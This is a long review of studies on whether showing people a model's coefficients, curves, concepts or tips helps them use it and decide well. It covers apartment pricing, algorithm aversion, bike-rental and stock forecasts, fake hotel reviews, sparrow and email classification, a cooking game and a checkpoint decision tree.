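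Participants saw the same $350,000 but mostly did not use it this way. The researchers were looking for weaknesses in the model and could take as long as they liked, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another and nobody had asked them to criticise the formula. Rudin's prediction that people would notice what a transparent model leaves out may therefore hold for people who audit a model but not for those who use it all day. An organisation could show the coefficients to auditors but leave them off the screen that staff use to make decisions.

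The researchers give other reasons for making models transparent. Policymakers may want to confirm that a model used in court doesn't depend on race or on a stand-in for it. Some users, such as field workers who apply a decision rule themselves, need to work out the answer, and people clearly found a model's output easiest to predict when the model was short and visible.

People might also be more willing to use a model if they can see its coefficients, though the experiments didn't test this. On ordinary apartments, having any model reduced people's average error from $331,000 to about $237,000, while the choice of display changed it by $16,000 at most. Suppose one apartment in a hundred is as odd as the one with three bathrooms, and seeing two coefficients adds $120,000 to the error on it. The extra error would then average only $1,200 per apartment. If visible coefficients persuaded even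 a few more people to use the model, the gain could easily be larger. This average is less reassuring in medicine or criminal justice, where one large mistake can do serious harm.

### Tests of the proposed remedies

The researchers suggested warning people about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. Later studies tested versions of these ideas, but mostly with black-box models, so the results apply only indirectly to linear models with visible coefficients.

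The warning in the fourth experiment was perfect because the researchers placed it by hand above two apartments they knew the model overpriced. They propose training a second model to detect unusual cases. Such a detector would miss some mistakes and flag many cases the main model handles well. People may stop reading warnings that are usually unnecessary. No study in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested an automatic warning alongside visible coefficients.

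*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested a milder way of directing attention, in which the AI asked questions that prompted people to reflect. The questions made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. Detailed explanations didn't significantly change how much people relied on the AI, although people found them helpful. This fits the idea that people need a reason to look at the case again more than they need further information about the model.

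Another option is to show people the model's mistakes on similar cases. Some participants in *Comparables XAI* raised their own estimates because they noticed that the AI's predictions for comparable houses were all too low. Similarly, a buyer who saw that the model had overpriced the 750-square-foot apartment by $541,000 might doubt its price for one with three bathrooms. This evidence comes from a few participants' remarks, so we can't tell how often people would reason this way.

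In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool that showed its findings either immediately or after they had made a provisional diagnosis. When they saw the findings immediately, they agreed with the AI more, even when it was wrong. Asking for a provisional diagnosis first reduced this effect, but also made the radiologists more likely to disregard the AI in general. Their diagnoses were slightly less accurate as a result, and they considered the tool less useful.

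*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed better when they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, but concludes that the overall effect of deciding first is not entirely clear. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies are hard to compare because they differ in when people see the AI's suggestion and in how researchers measure trust.

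*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a more radical version, in which a human and an AI judge each case independently and a human who has not seen the AI's output approves the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, with or without explanations, except when people's own accuracy was no better than a coin toss. The apartment results suggest one reason independence might help, since people who had no model were the most accurate on the overpriced two-bathroom apartment.

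Hiding explanations until people ask for them might reduce overload. Cau and Spano (2025) studied this kind of display in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They let people request explanations, and those who asked for help were less confident. The four types of explanation led to no significant differences in accuracy or overreliance, according to an announcement of the study, CG3HCI's *Paper Accepted at IUI 2025* (2025). But comparing types of explanation doesn't show whether people do better when an explanation is hidden at first than when it is always on the screen.

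*From Text to Trust* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the amount of information matters. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would be rearrested, with help from an AI model and written analyses from a language model. Showing all the analyses at once did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance. The researchers suggest that the amount of text may have made it hard to pick out what mattered, but did not test this explanation separately. Researchers could easily run a direct test for linear models with the apartment data by showing some people the coefficients all the time, letting others open them with a click, and comparing the prices the two groups give the apartment with three bathrooms.

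## Are people more willing to use a model they can see into?

In the apartment experiments, people who were given a model always saw its prediction. At work, people can often ignore a model, however accurate it is. Visible coefficients hardly changed how closely people followed a prediction already on their screen, but seeing how a model works might still affect whether people use it at all.

### Why people turn down a model that predicts better than they do

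Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than people do. "Algorithm" here means any fixed forecasting formula, so people can be averse to a points system or a linear model as well as to a black box. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used such formulas to make clinical predictions.

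In a 2015 experiment, the same three researchers had people choose between relying entirely on an algorithm's forecasts and relying entirely on their own. Most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance chose the algorithm. People who had first watched it make forecasts, and therefore some mistakes, were much more likely to prefer human forecasts, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. This may be because, as Einhorn suggested in 1986, people expect any algorithm to make mistakes but believe that a human could get everything right.

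The aversion is far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and point out that many rely on search engines, spell-checkers and film recommendations. They add that companies selling algorithmic advice often try hard to present it as human.

Showing people the model could make them more or less willing to use it. A visible formula may reassure someone who dislikes accepting a number without seeing how it was calculated. But it may also expose the model's flaws, as the bathroom coefficient did for the researchers who ran the apartment experiments.

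### A small amount of control

Dietvorst and colleagues tried to make people more willing to use a model without showing them the model. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of those who took the test. Participants learned that analysts had built a statistical model from thousands of students' records, and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy, and most had to decide in advance whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine the bonus.

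The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. A second study, with 816 people on Mechanical Turk and a smaller bonus, tested tighter limits on these changes.

| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
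| Mechanical Turk | None | 47% |
| Mechanical Turk | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Mechanical Turk | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| Mechanical Turk | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

Letting people change a forecast by up to 2 percentiles raised uptake almost as much as letting them change it by up to 10, even though a change of 2 can remove only about a ninth of a typical error of 17.5. People with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by only 5.0 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast but care little about how much.

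An adjustable model is also a better offer than a fixed one, because people who like its forecasts can leave them alone. This could explain some of the increase in the laboratory, where people could completely overrule half of the forecasts. It can hardly explain why allowing a 2-percentile adjustment led another 21 people in every hundred to use the model. The effect also doesn't seem to be limited to algorithms, since people in a supplementary study were keener on another participant's forecasts if they could modify them.

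People who could adjust the model made smaller errors, because more of them used it. In a third study, participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again. This is encouraging because people tend to turn against a model after they see it make mistakes.

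### Forecasting bike rentals with and without the curves

Participants in these studies never saw the model, although it was a linear regression simple enough to print. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with an additive model and showed its curves to about half of the participants. They wanted to know whether transparency could replace control, or whether the two would work better together.

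The 280 participants, recruited on Prolific, forecast hourly bike rentals from the time of day, the type of day and four facts about the weather. Everyone learned that average demand was 190 bikes an hour and that the model's forecasts were off by about 80 bikes on average. Participants could earn up to £5 for accurate forecasts. One group chose whether to use the model's forecasts, but couldn't change them. A second group had the same choice, but could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw all the forecasts and could use them as they liked, so only the first two groups, 180 people in total, had to decide whether to use the model.

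Letting people adjust the forecasts had much the same effect as before. Of those who could adjust them, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't (p = 0.003). Seeing the curves made little difference: 63.9% of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of people who didn't (p = 0.724).

The second comparison is too imprecise to show that transparency has no effect. Its margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the curves might have raised uptake by up to 18 points or lowered it by up to 10. An 18-point increase would be nearly as large as the observed effect of control.

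The researchers also measured how far people's forecasts were from the true number of rentals. The table gives the average error in bikes.

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Curves visible | Curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject them | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Adjust them by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Use them freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |
| All groups | 108.8 | 115.9 |

People who saw the curves had smaller errors at every level of control, but the overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need 1,289 people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect on errors this small. By the standard formula, even an 80% chance of detecting a gap in uptake as small as the one they observed would require more than 5,000 people.

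Getting even slightly more people to accept the model would still be useful here, because those who rejected it did badly. If the model's error was about 80 bikes on these forecasts too, people in the accept-or-reject group who relied on themselves must have been off by about 180 on average. Each percentage point increase in acceptance would then lower the group's average error by about one bike.

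Being able to adjust the forecasts helped about as much with the curves as without them, so there is no evidence here that transparency can replace control or make it more effective. But each of the six groups had only 40 to 56 people, so the experiment could have detected only a large interaction between transparency and control.

### One look at the curves

The study was also a weak test of transparency in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix. People saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, and Bohlen and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone studied the curves. Participants could change a forecast without effort, but learning anything from six graphs took work, and they may have seen no reason to do it.

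The curves also described the model in general, so someone deciding whether to trust its forecast for a particular hour would have had to look up six values and add the contributions. If the screen had shown how each input raised or lowered the forecast for that hour, people could have compared those effects with their own reasoning, case by case. The researchers suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the forecast changes.

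Both groups also knew the model's average error, which was the same for each. An average error is probably more useful than a model's curves for deciding whether to use the model. Transparency might matter more where nobody can give users an error rate they believe, or where people have worked with a model for months rather than the 20 minutes or so that this experiment lasted.

It's hard to predict the result of a better test. People who engaged with the curves might have found the model sensible and accepted it, or found something to object to.

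### Overriding a model because one understands it

Something like the second reaction appeared in a field experiment at a large fashion company. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. They studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, whose brands include Coach and Kate Spade.

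Half of the recommendations came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other half came from a machine learning model that employees could not easily interpret, which used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays. Employees accepted more of the second model's recommendations and performed better with them. Brown reports that where the two models were about equally good, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts, lower sales and lower revenue. Brown does not give the size of these differences.

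To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the stock decisions. Their main explanation is what they call overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a readable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it. When a recommendation looked odd, employees made up a story about how the model had arrived at it, which often gave them a reason to overrule it.

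An invented example shows how this can happen. A shop sold 10 handbags last week, 6 the week before and 4 the week before that, and the model gives those weeks weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its forecast is 5 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 7.6, so it recommends sending 8 bags. An employee who expected to send 5 can see that last week's sales account for most of the forecast, recall that a coach party visited the shop, and conclude that the forecast is too high because last week was unusual. The employee may be right, but most weeks contain some event that could explain a high or low figure, and the employee will tend to look for one only when the recommendation is unwelcome. The machine learning model would not show the employee how much last week's sales contributed to its forecast.

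The interviews make this explanation believable, but the experiment can't show that readability caused the overriding, because the two models differed in other ways. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this second cause social proofing and think it worked together with the model's opacity. The models also used different information, so an employee who overruled a three-week average just before a holiday may have been correcting for a gap that the other model didn't have.

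The company could have separated these causes by using the same weighted average for every decision and showing the formula for only half of the decisions. No later version of the study seems to have done this. The study still appears as a working paper from October 2022 on MIT's list of Kellogg's publications, which includes work from November 2025.

### When a good method looks too simple

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave people algorithmic advice for a forecasting task and explained the principle behind the algorithm to only one group. The algorithm was simple but optimal, so participants had no good reason to depart from its advice. People who got the explanation understood the algorithm better, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

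This is better evidence than the fashion experiment that an explanation can by itself put people off, though the reason may be different. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) found, in laboratory experiments with identical advice, that the effect of transparency depended on whether people thought the algorithm was complex enough for the job. Those who thought it was too simple were much less willing to use its advice.

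The fashion employees may have had the same feeling about an average of three weeks' sales. If so, they overruled it more because it looked crude than because they were overconfident in their understanding of it. The two explanations call for different remedies. A company could show employees who find the method crude how well it has performed against more elaborate ones. Employees who overestimate their own understanding would need evidence about how their past overrides turned out.

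### Jokes and markdowns

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives more support to the idea that understanding a model makes people more willing to use it. The study compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. *It's No Joke*, a post about the research, describes a test with 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The system predicted better than strangers, friends and family members, yet people were averse to relying on it. Bohlen and colleagues cite the study as showing that this aversion decreases when people can follow the system's reasoning.

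*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) studied how closely managers at Zara followed a system that recommended clearance prices. According to IESE Insight's account of data from seven sales campaigns, most managers were more likely to deviate from the recommended prices when they had too many to check. Zara then revised its dashboards to show managers the revenue they had achieved in a form that was easier to interpret, and the managers who had overridden the system most began to follow it more.

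The feedback at Zara, however, was about results. Managers who see that overriding the system brought in less money learn about their own judgement, whereas reading a formula mostly shows employees where it might be wrong. The Zara and Tapestry findings therefore don't contradict each other, although both are about making an algorithm's advice easier to understand.

### Why the results point in different directions

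Different stakes may explain part of the difference in results, but they can't explain all of it. Following a bad joke recommendation wastes a few seconds, while sending the wrong stock to a shop loses sales and may displease a manager. People with more to lose may check a recommendation more carefully, and a visible formula gives them something to check. But people in the laboratory used the optimal advice less once they understood it, even though they presumably had no more at stake than the participants who judged jokes.

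Expertise probably matters more. Stock allocators have theories about why a handbag sells, so they can nearly always think of something that a three-week average leaves out. Few people recruited on Prolific have such theories about bike rentals. The bike participants who could use the forecasts freely were able to override the model because of something they saw in its curves, yet their average error was 6 bikes lower than that of people who hadn't seen the curves. The margin of error was about 10 bikes, so seeing the curves could have raised their error by a few bikes at most. No one seems to have run the same experiment on both experts and novices, so it is still only a reasonable guess that expertise explains the difference.

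It also matters whether the model is better than its user, as it usually was in these studies. Only 68 of the 280 bike participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its forecasts. The joke recommender outperformed spouses, and no method could do better than the optimal advice. In all these cases, anything that made people more willing to use the model was likely to improve their results. This isn't true of every workplace. An employee who knows that a shop will be closed for repairs next week should overrule a forecast based on average sales (the broken-leg problem).

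### Limiting the number of overrides

To benefit from such knowledge without inviting constant second-guessing, an employer can limit how often people may overrule the model. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system decided how much of each product to stock. Some workers could not change its decisions, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

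Workers who could override the system freely cut inventory by 1.95%, but sales fell by 1.19%. Those limited to two overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because they had to save their overrides for the products where they had the strongest reasons to intervene. The benefits were greatest among experienced workers, who presumably had the most knowledge that the system lacked.

Like the 2-percentile adjustment, the limit leaves people some control while the model still determines most of the outcome. The vending experiment didn't vary whether workers could see how the system made its decisions. A limit on overrides might suit a readable model particularly well, since the allocators' stories about the three-week average cost the company most when they could act on all of them. Nobody seems to have tested a readable model with limited overrides on professionals.

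## Does seeing the model lead to better decisions?

People can use a readable model while they decide, or study it beforehand and decide without it. A loan officer with the weights on the screen might notice that the score counts a late payment that the bank has admitted was an error. Another might learn from the weights that one late payment matters as much as 5,000 of debt, and remember this when no score is available. Researchers have tested both uses, mostly on tasks where they know the right answer.

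### When it pays to overrule a model

Anyone who has a model's prediction can simply copy it, so the model's own accuracy is the score to beat. In a decision with two possible answers, overruling the model either corrects a mistake or creates one:

person's accuracy = model's accuracy + mistakes corrected − mistakes created

If a model is right in 80 out of 100 cases and someone overrules it 20 times, correcting 12 mistakes and creating 8, they are right in 84 cases. People therefore do better than the model only if more than half of the predictions they overrule are wrong. When the model is fairly accurate, they can hardly do this without information that the model doesn't use.

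### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and Mechanical Turk workers wrote the fake ones about imagined stays. The model was a linear classifier with a weight for each word, and it classified 87% of the test reviews correctly.

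Each display was shown to 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. Some displays highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, but didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that could have revealed the prediction.

| What people saw with the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
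| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without a label helped only slightly, and perhaps only because participants had practised on three reviews first. One participant noticed that the fake practice review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for those words afterwards.

When shown with the model's predicted label, highlights seem to have helped mainly by making people follow the model more often. People who saw both followed 78.7% of the predictions. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. Only about 16% of the predictions they overruled were wrong, compared with 13% if they had overruled at random. People who saw the label with random words highlighted followed 73.4% of the predictions, which was more than with the label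 alone but less than with the real highlights.

People were also insensitive to the accuracy figure. When Lai and Tan falsely stated that the model was 50% accurate, people still did better than with no figure, because they followed the model more. Adding that 50% meant "5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect.

The participants saw the same text that the model used and were no better than chance without help, so they had no useful knowledge to add. One had managed hotels and read many guests' comment cards, but got only 10 out of 20 right. Participants would have done best by accepting every prediction, as they would have for ordinary apartments in the pricing experiments. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether visible weights help people who have useful knowledge to add.

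### Emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), people did tasks in which they could see things the model had missed. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first judges whether each of several named concepts is present, and a simpler model then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Here the simpler model was a logistic regression with six concepts, which was short enough to read, but the neural network was a black box.

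In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph, with concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Some participants could also switch a concept on or off and see whether the prediction changed.

The logistic regression multiplies each concept's value, between −1 and 1, by a weight. Suppose the network fails to detect a bird's stripes and gives "striped chest" a value of −0.5. If a participant switches the concept on, its value becomes 1. If the weight is 2, the concept's contribution rises from −1 to 2, which may change the predicted species. Participants saw the concepts but not the weights, though they could get some idea of them by switching different concepts and watching the prediction.

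Everyone judged ten items without learning the answers. The model was right on eight and wrong on two.

| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

The overall difference between seeing concepts and seeing only the label was not statistically significant in either study. The concepts did seem to reduce overreliance on the model when people judged emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw only the label gave the same wrong answer 45% of the time, compared with 32% for people who also saw fixed concepts (p = 0.047). Participants didn't answer before seeing the prediction, so some may have made the same mistake without it. For sparrows, the averages imply that people in both groups agreed with roughly half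 of the wrong predictions.

Being able to change the concepts helped most with the sparrows. Participants changed 33% of the concepts the network had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They identified 88% of birds correctly when they changed something and 79% when they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues think this is partly because it is easier to see whether a bird has a striped chest than to agree on whether an email applies time pressure.

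About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because it drops the least active people from one group and keeps everyone in the other. The researchers respond that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But effort may matter more when people have to study unfamiliar birds than when they read emails.

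Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between displays, but people who had changed concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice. This may be a reasonable reaction to finding its mistakes.

These participants knew more than the hotel participants did. They were right about three-quarters of the time without help, and they had the whole email or photograph, while the logistic regression had only six values. This probably explains why people who saw the concepts could score slightly above the model. The lead is only two or three points, with about 90 people in each group, so it could be partly luck.

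### A tree that predicts another model's mistakes

Telling people where a model tends to fail is another way to help them decide when to overrule it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, did this for a random forest, a black box that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers then trained a single decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right.

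The researchers used this tree to sort cases into groups and showed some participants the forest's accuracy "for similar individuals", such as 82.5%. Other participants saw the forest's own confidence in each prediction. No participants saw the tree itself, which had 517 nodes on ten levels, because the researchers thought that even one path through it might overwhelm people.

The 272 participants judged 40 people each and learned the correct answer every time. Those without a model were right 78.0% of the time. Average accuracy was 79.0% for those who saw only the prediction, 79.6% for those who had also learned that the forest was 80% accurate, 82.5% for those who saw the forest's confidence, and 81.5% for those who saw the figure from the tree. Only the last two groups did significantly better than participants without a model.

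The researchers chose the forest's mistakes so that half came with a figure below 80%, which was a useful warning, and half came with a misleadingly high figure. The table shows approximately how often people followed the forest, calculated from the published regressions for someone of average age and practice score.

| Forest's prediction | Prediction alone | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
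|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 63% | 50% | 48% |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 84% | 94% | 91% |

People clearly used the figures, which helped when the figures were informative and hurt when they weren't. Across all the forest's mistakes, these effects largely cancelled out, and neither figure significantly reduced overreliance. The benefit in practice would depend on how often the forest's mistakes come with a low figure, and the tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the forest was right.

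Behzad and colleagues suggest that people judged when to trust the forest slightly better with the tree's figure than with the forest's confidence. The evidence is weak, because the differences were not significant and people who saw the confidence scored a point higher.

Participants had no private information about the people they judged, but they knew something about jobs and pay. On their own they were nearly as accurate as the forest, and presumably made some different mistakes. People in that position can make better decisions by using their own judgement where the model is weak and relying on the model elsewhere.

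### Learning from a model's weights

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan returned to the hotel reviews to test whether people could learn to spot fakes themselves. They ran three experiments with 480 people each. The linear classifier was now right on 86.3% of the test reviews.

In the first experiment, most participants took a short tutorial and then judged 20 reviews without help. Some read guidelines taken from earlier papers, for example that genuine reviews contain more concrete detail about a room and its location. Others judged ten practice reviews, and after each one saw the answer and the most heavily weighted words, coloured by whether they suggested a genuine or a fake review.

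Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%. Every trained group did better than people without training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for practice reviews chosen at random. Reviews that an algorithm chose to cover or repeat the most important words were no better than random ones. Still, 90% of those who got both guidelines and examples called the training useful.

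The weights showed people which words mattered but not why. "Chicago" suggests a fake review, for example, because people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places. In a separate study with 16 students, all 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why the words counted as they did, and several just memorised words. The wine and mushroom experiment suggested that people may recall a few weights quite easily, but this classifier had a weight for every word in its vocabulary.

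In the second experiment, everyone had the tutorial, and some people also saw highlights on the reviews they had to judge. Highlights in a single colour didn't help significantly. When the colours showed which label each word pointed to, accuracy rose to about 70%, and adding the predicted label didn't raise it significantly further. But two-colour highlights come close to showing the label, because someone who sees eight words in the "fake" colour and two in the other can guess the prediction without having learned anything about fake reviews. The improvement is therefore better evidence that people can use a model case by case than that they learn from it.

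The third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural network that classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. Because BERT is a black box, the researchers had to derive its highlights in other ways. They used LIME, which computes separate weights for each case, and BERT's attention values, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each word but not which label the word supports. People did best with the linear classifier's weights, second best with LIME, and worst with attention. Training improved accuracy with all three but did not change their order.

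The comparison with attention isn't quite fair, because those highlights couldn't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. LIME's highlights could, and they still helped people less than the linear weights did, even though BERT was more accurate than the linear model. This is good evidence that people can learn more from a simpler model. It doesn't show that they would make better decisions with the simpler model's predictions, since people who could see BERT's predictions and accepted them all would have been right about 91% of the time.

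As before, people's own judgment did not improve on the classifier's predictions for these reviews. Lai and colleagues point out that this could change with new data. A review of a New York hotel might mention "Chicago" in a specific comparison with another trip, and a person who understood why the word usually suggests a fake could allow for that. The experiments could not test this because all the test reviews were about Chicago hotels.

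### One rule at a time

People might learn more from one well-chosen rule than from a long list of weights. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a computer game in which players assign a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef is slow at plating and the server is slow at cooking, so players often have to choose between giving someone an unsuitable task and leaving them idle until a better one comes up.

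The researchers recorded people playing without advice, then used an algorithm to find the most useful tip. For each possible tip, it goes through the recorded games and replaces the player's action with the tip's action wherever the tip applies. It then adds up the value of all the actions:

value of a tip = average over games of the sum of Q(situation, action)

Q is the best result still possible after taking that action in that situation. Suppose a player left the server idle and could then finish in 24 more steps at best, but could have finished in 22 by having the server cook. A tip to have the server cook would be credited with two steps at that point. Tips get little credit for changing actions that barely affect the number of steps needed to finish, even if they change many of them.

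When all three workers were present, the algorithm chose the tip "chef should never plate". In a harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and the algorithm chose "server should cook twice". The table gives final-round results for 1,317 people in the first version and 1,011 in the second.

| | All workers present | Chef gone |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps possible | 20 | 34 |
| Average steps with the algorithm's tip | 22.5 | 37.1 |
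| Played perfectly with the algorithm's tip | 35% | 19% |
| Played perfectly in the other groups | 24% to 29% | Under 1% |

The other groups got no tip, a tip that earlier players had voted for, or a tip from a cruder algorithm that looked for frequent differences between human and perfect play. With the chef gone, the cruder algorithm's tip was "sous-chef should plate twice". This is part of perfect play, yet people who read it did worse than people with no tip. It concerned a late stage of the game and didn't help them with the cooking, which was slowing them down. The earlier players suggested that the server should cook once. People followed this tip more readily, probably because it seemed more sensible, but following it made a perfect game impossible.

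Many people at first ignored the tip that a slow cook should cook twice, but the share who followed it more than doubled over four rounds. People also began to make other optimal moves that the tip didn't mention, such as having the sous-chef plate. They seem to have used the tip as a starting point for working out the rest of the optimal strategy.

This may be why paying people to follow the tip saved so few steps. In another experiment with 1,496 people, paying them in the first two rounds without the chef raised the share who followed the tip in the last round by 18 percentage points, but saved only 0.4 steps on average. Combining payment with the message that successful players had followed the tip raised that share by 13 points and saved almost no steps.

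The researchers' solution accounted for everything the players knew about the kitchen, so everyone could have played perfectly if a computer had dictated every move. A tip makes more sense when people have to act by themselves or know things that nobody has recorded. Bastani and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to jobs such as scheduling staff, but real workplaces are less predictable than the game, and the best course of action is harder to calculate.

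### A tree for military checkpoints

Soldiers at a checkpoint have to decide quickly whether an approaching vehicle is hostile, and they may not have a computer. In 2016, Keller and Katsikopoulos proposed a short decision tree to help them. Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths* reports that they based the tree on military literature and on interviews with eight German military personnel who had served at checkpoints in Kosovo or fought in Afghanistan.

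The tree's first question is whether the vehicle contains more than one person. If it does, the soldier treats it as safe and asks nothing further. According to Science News, this question was enough to identify harmless vehicles in 84% of cases. The magazine also reports that suicide attackers succeeded against NATO forces in Afghanistan seven times in the period studied, each time alone in the vehicle.

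Seven attacks are few to base a rule on, and attackers who learned the rule could bring a passenger. A soldier may also have good reason to overrule the tree if they know something it leaves out, such as a warning about a particular car. The figures measure how well the tree's first question fits past incidents. They don't measure whether soldiers would remember the tree and apply it correctly in the seconds before a car reaches them.
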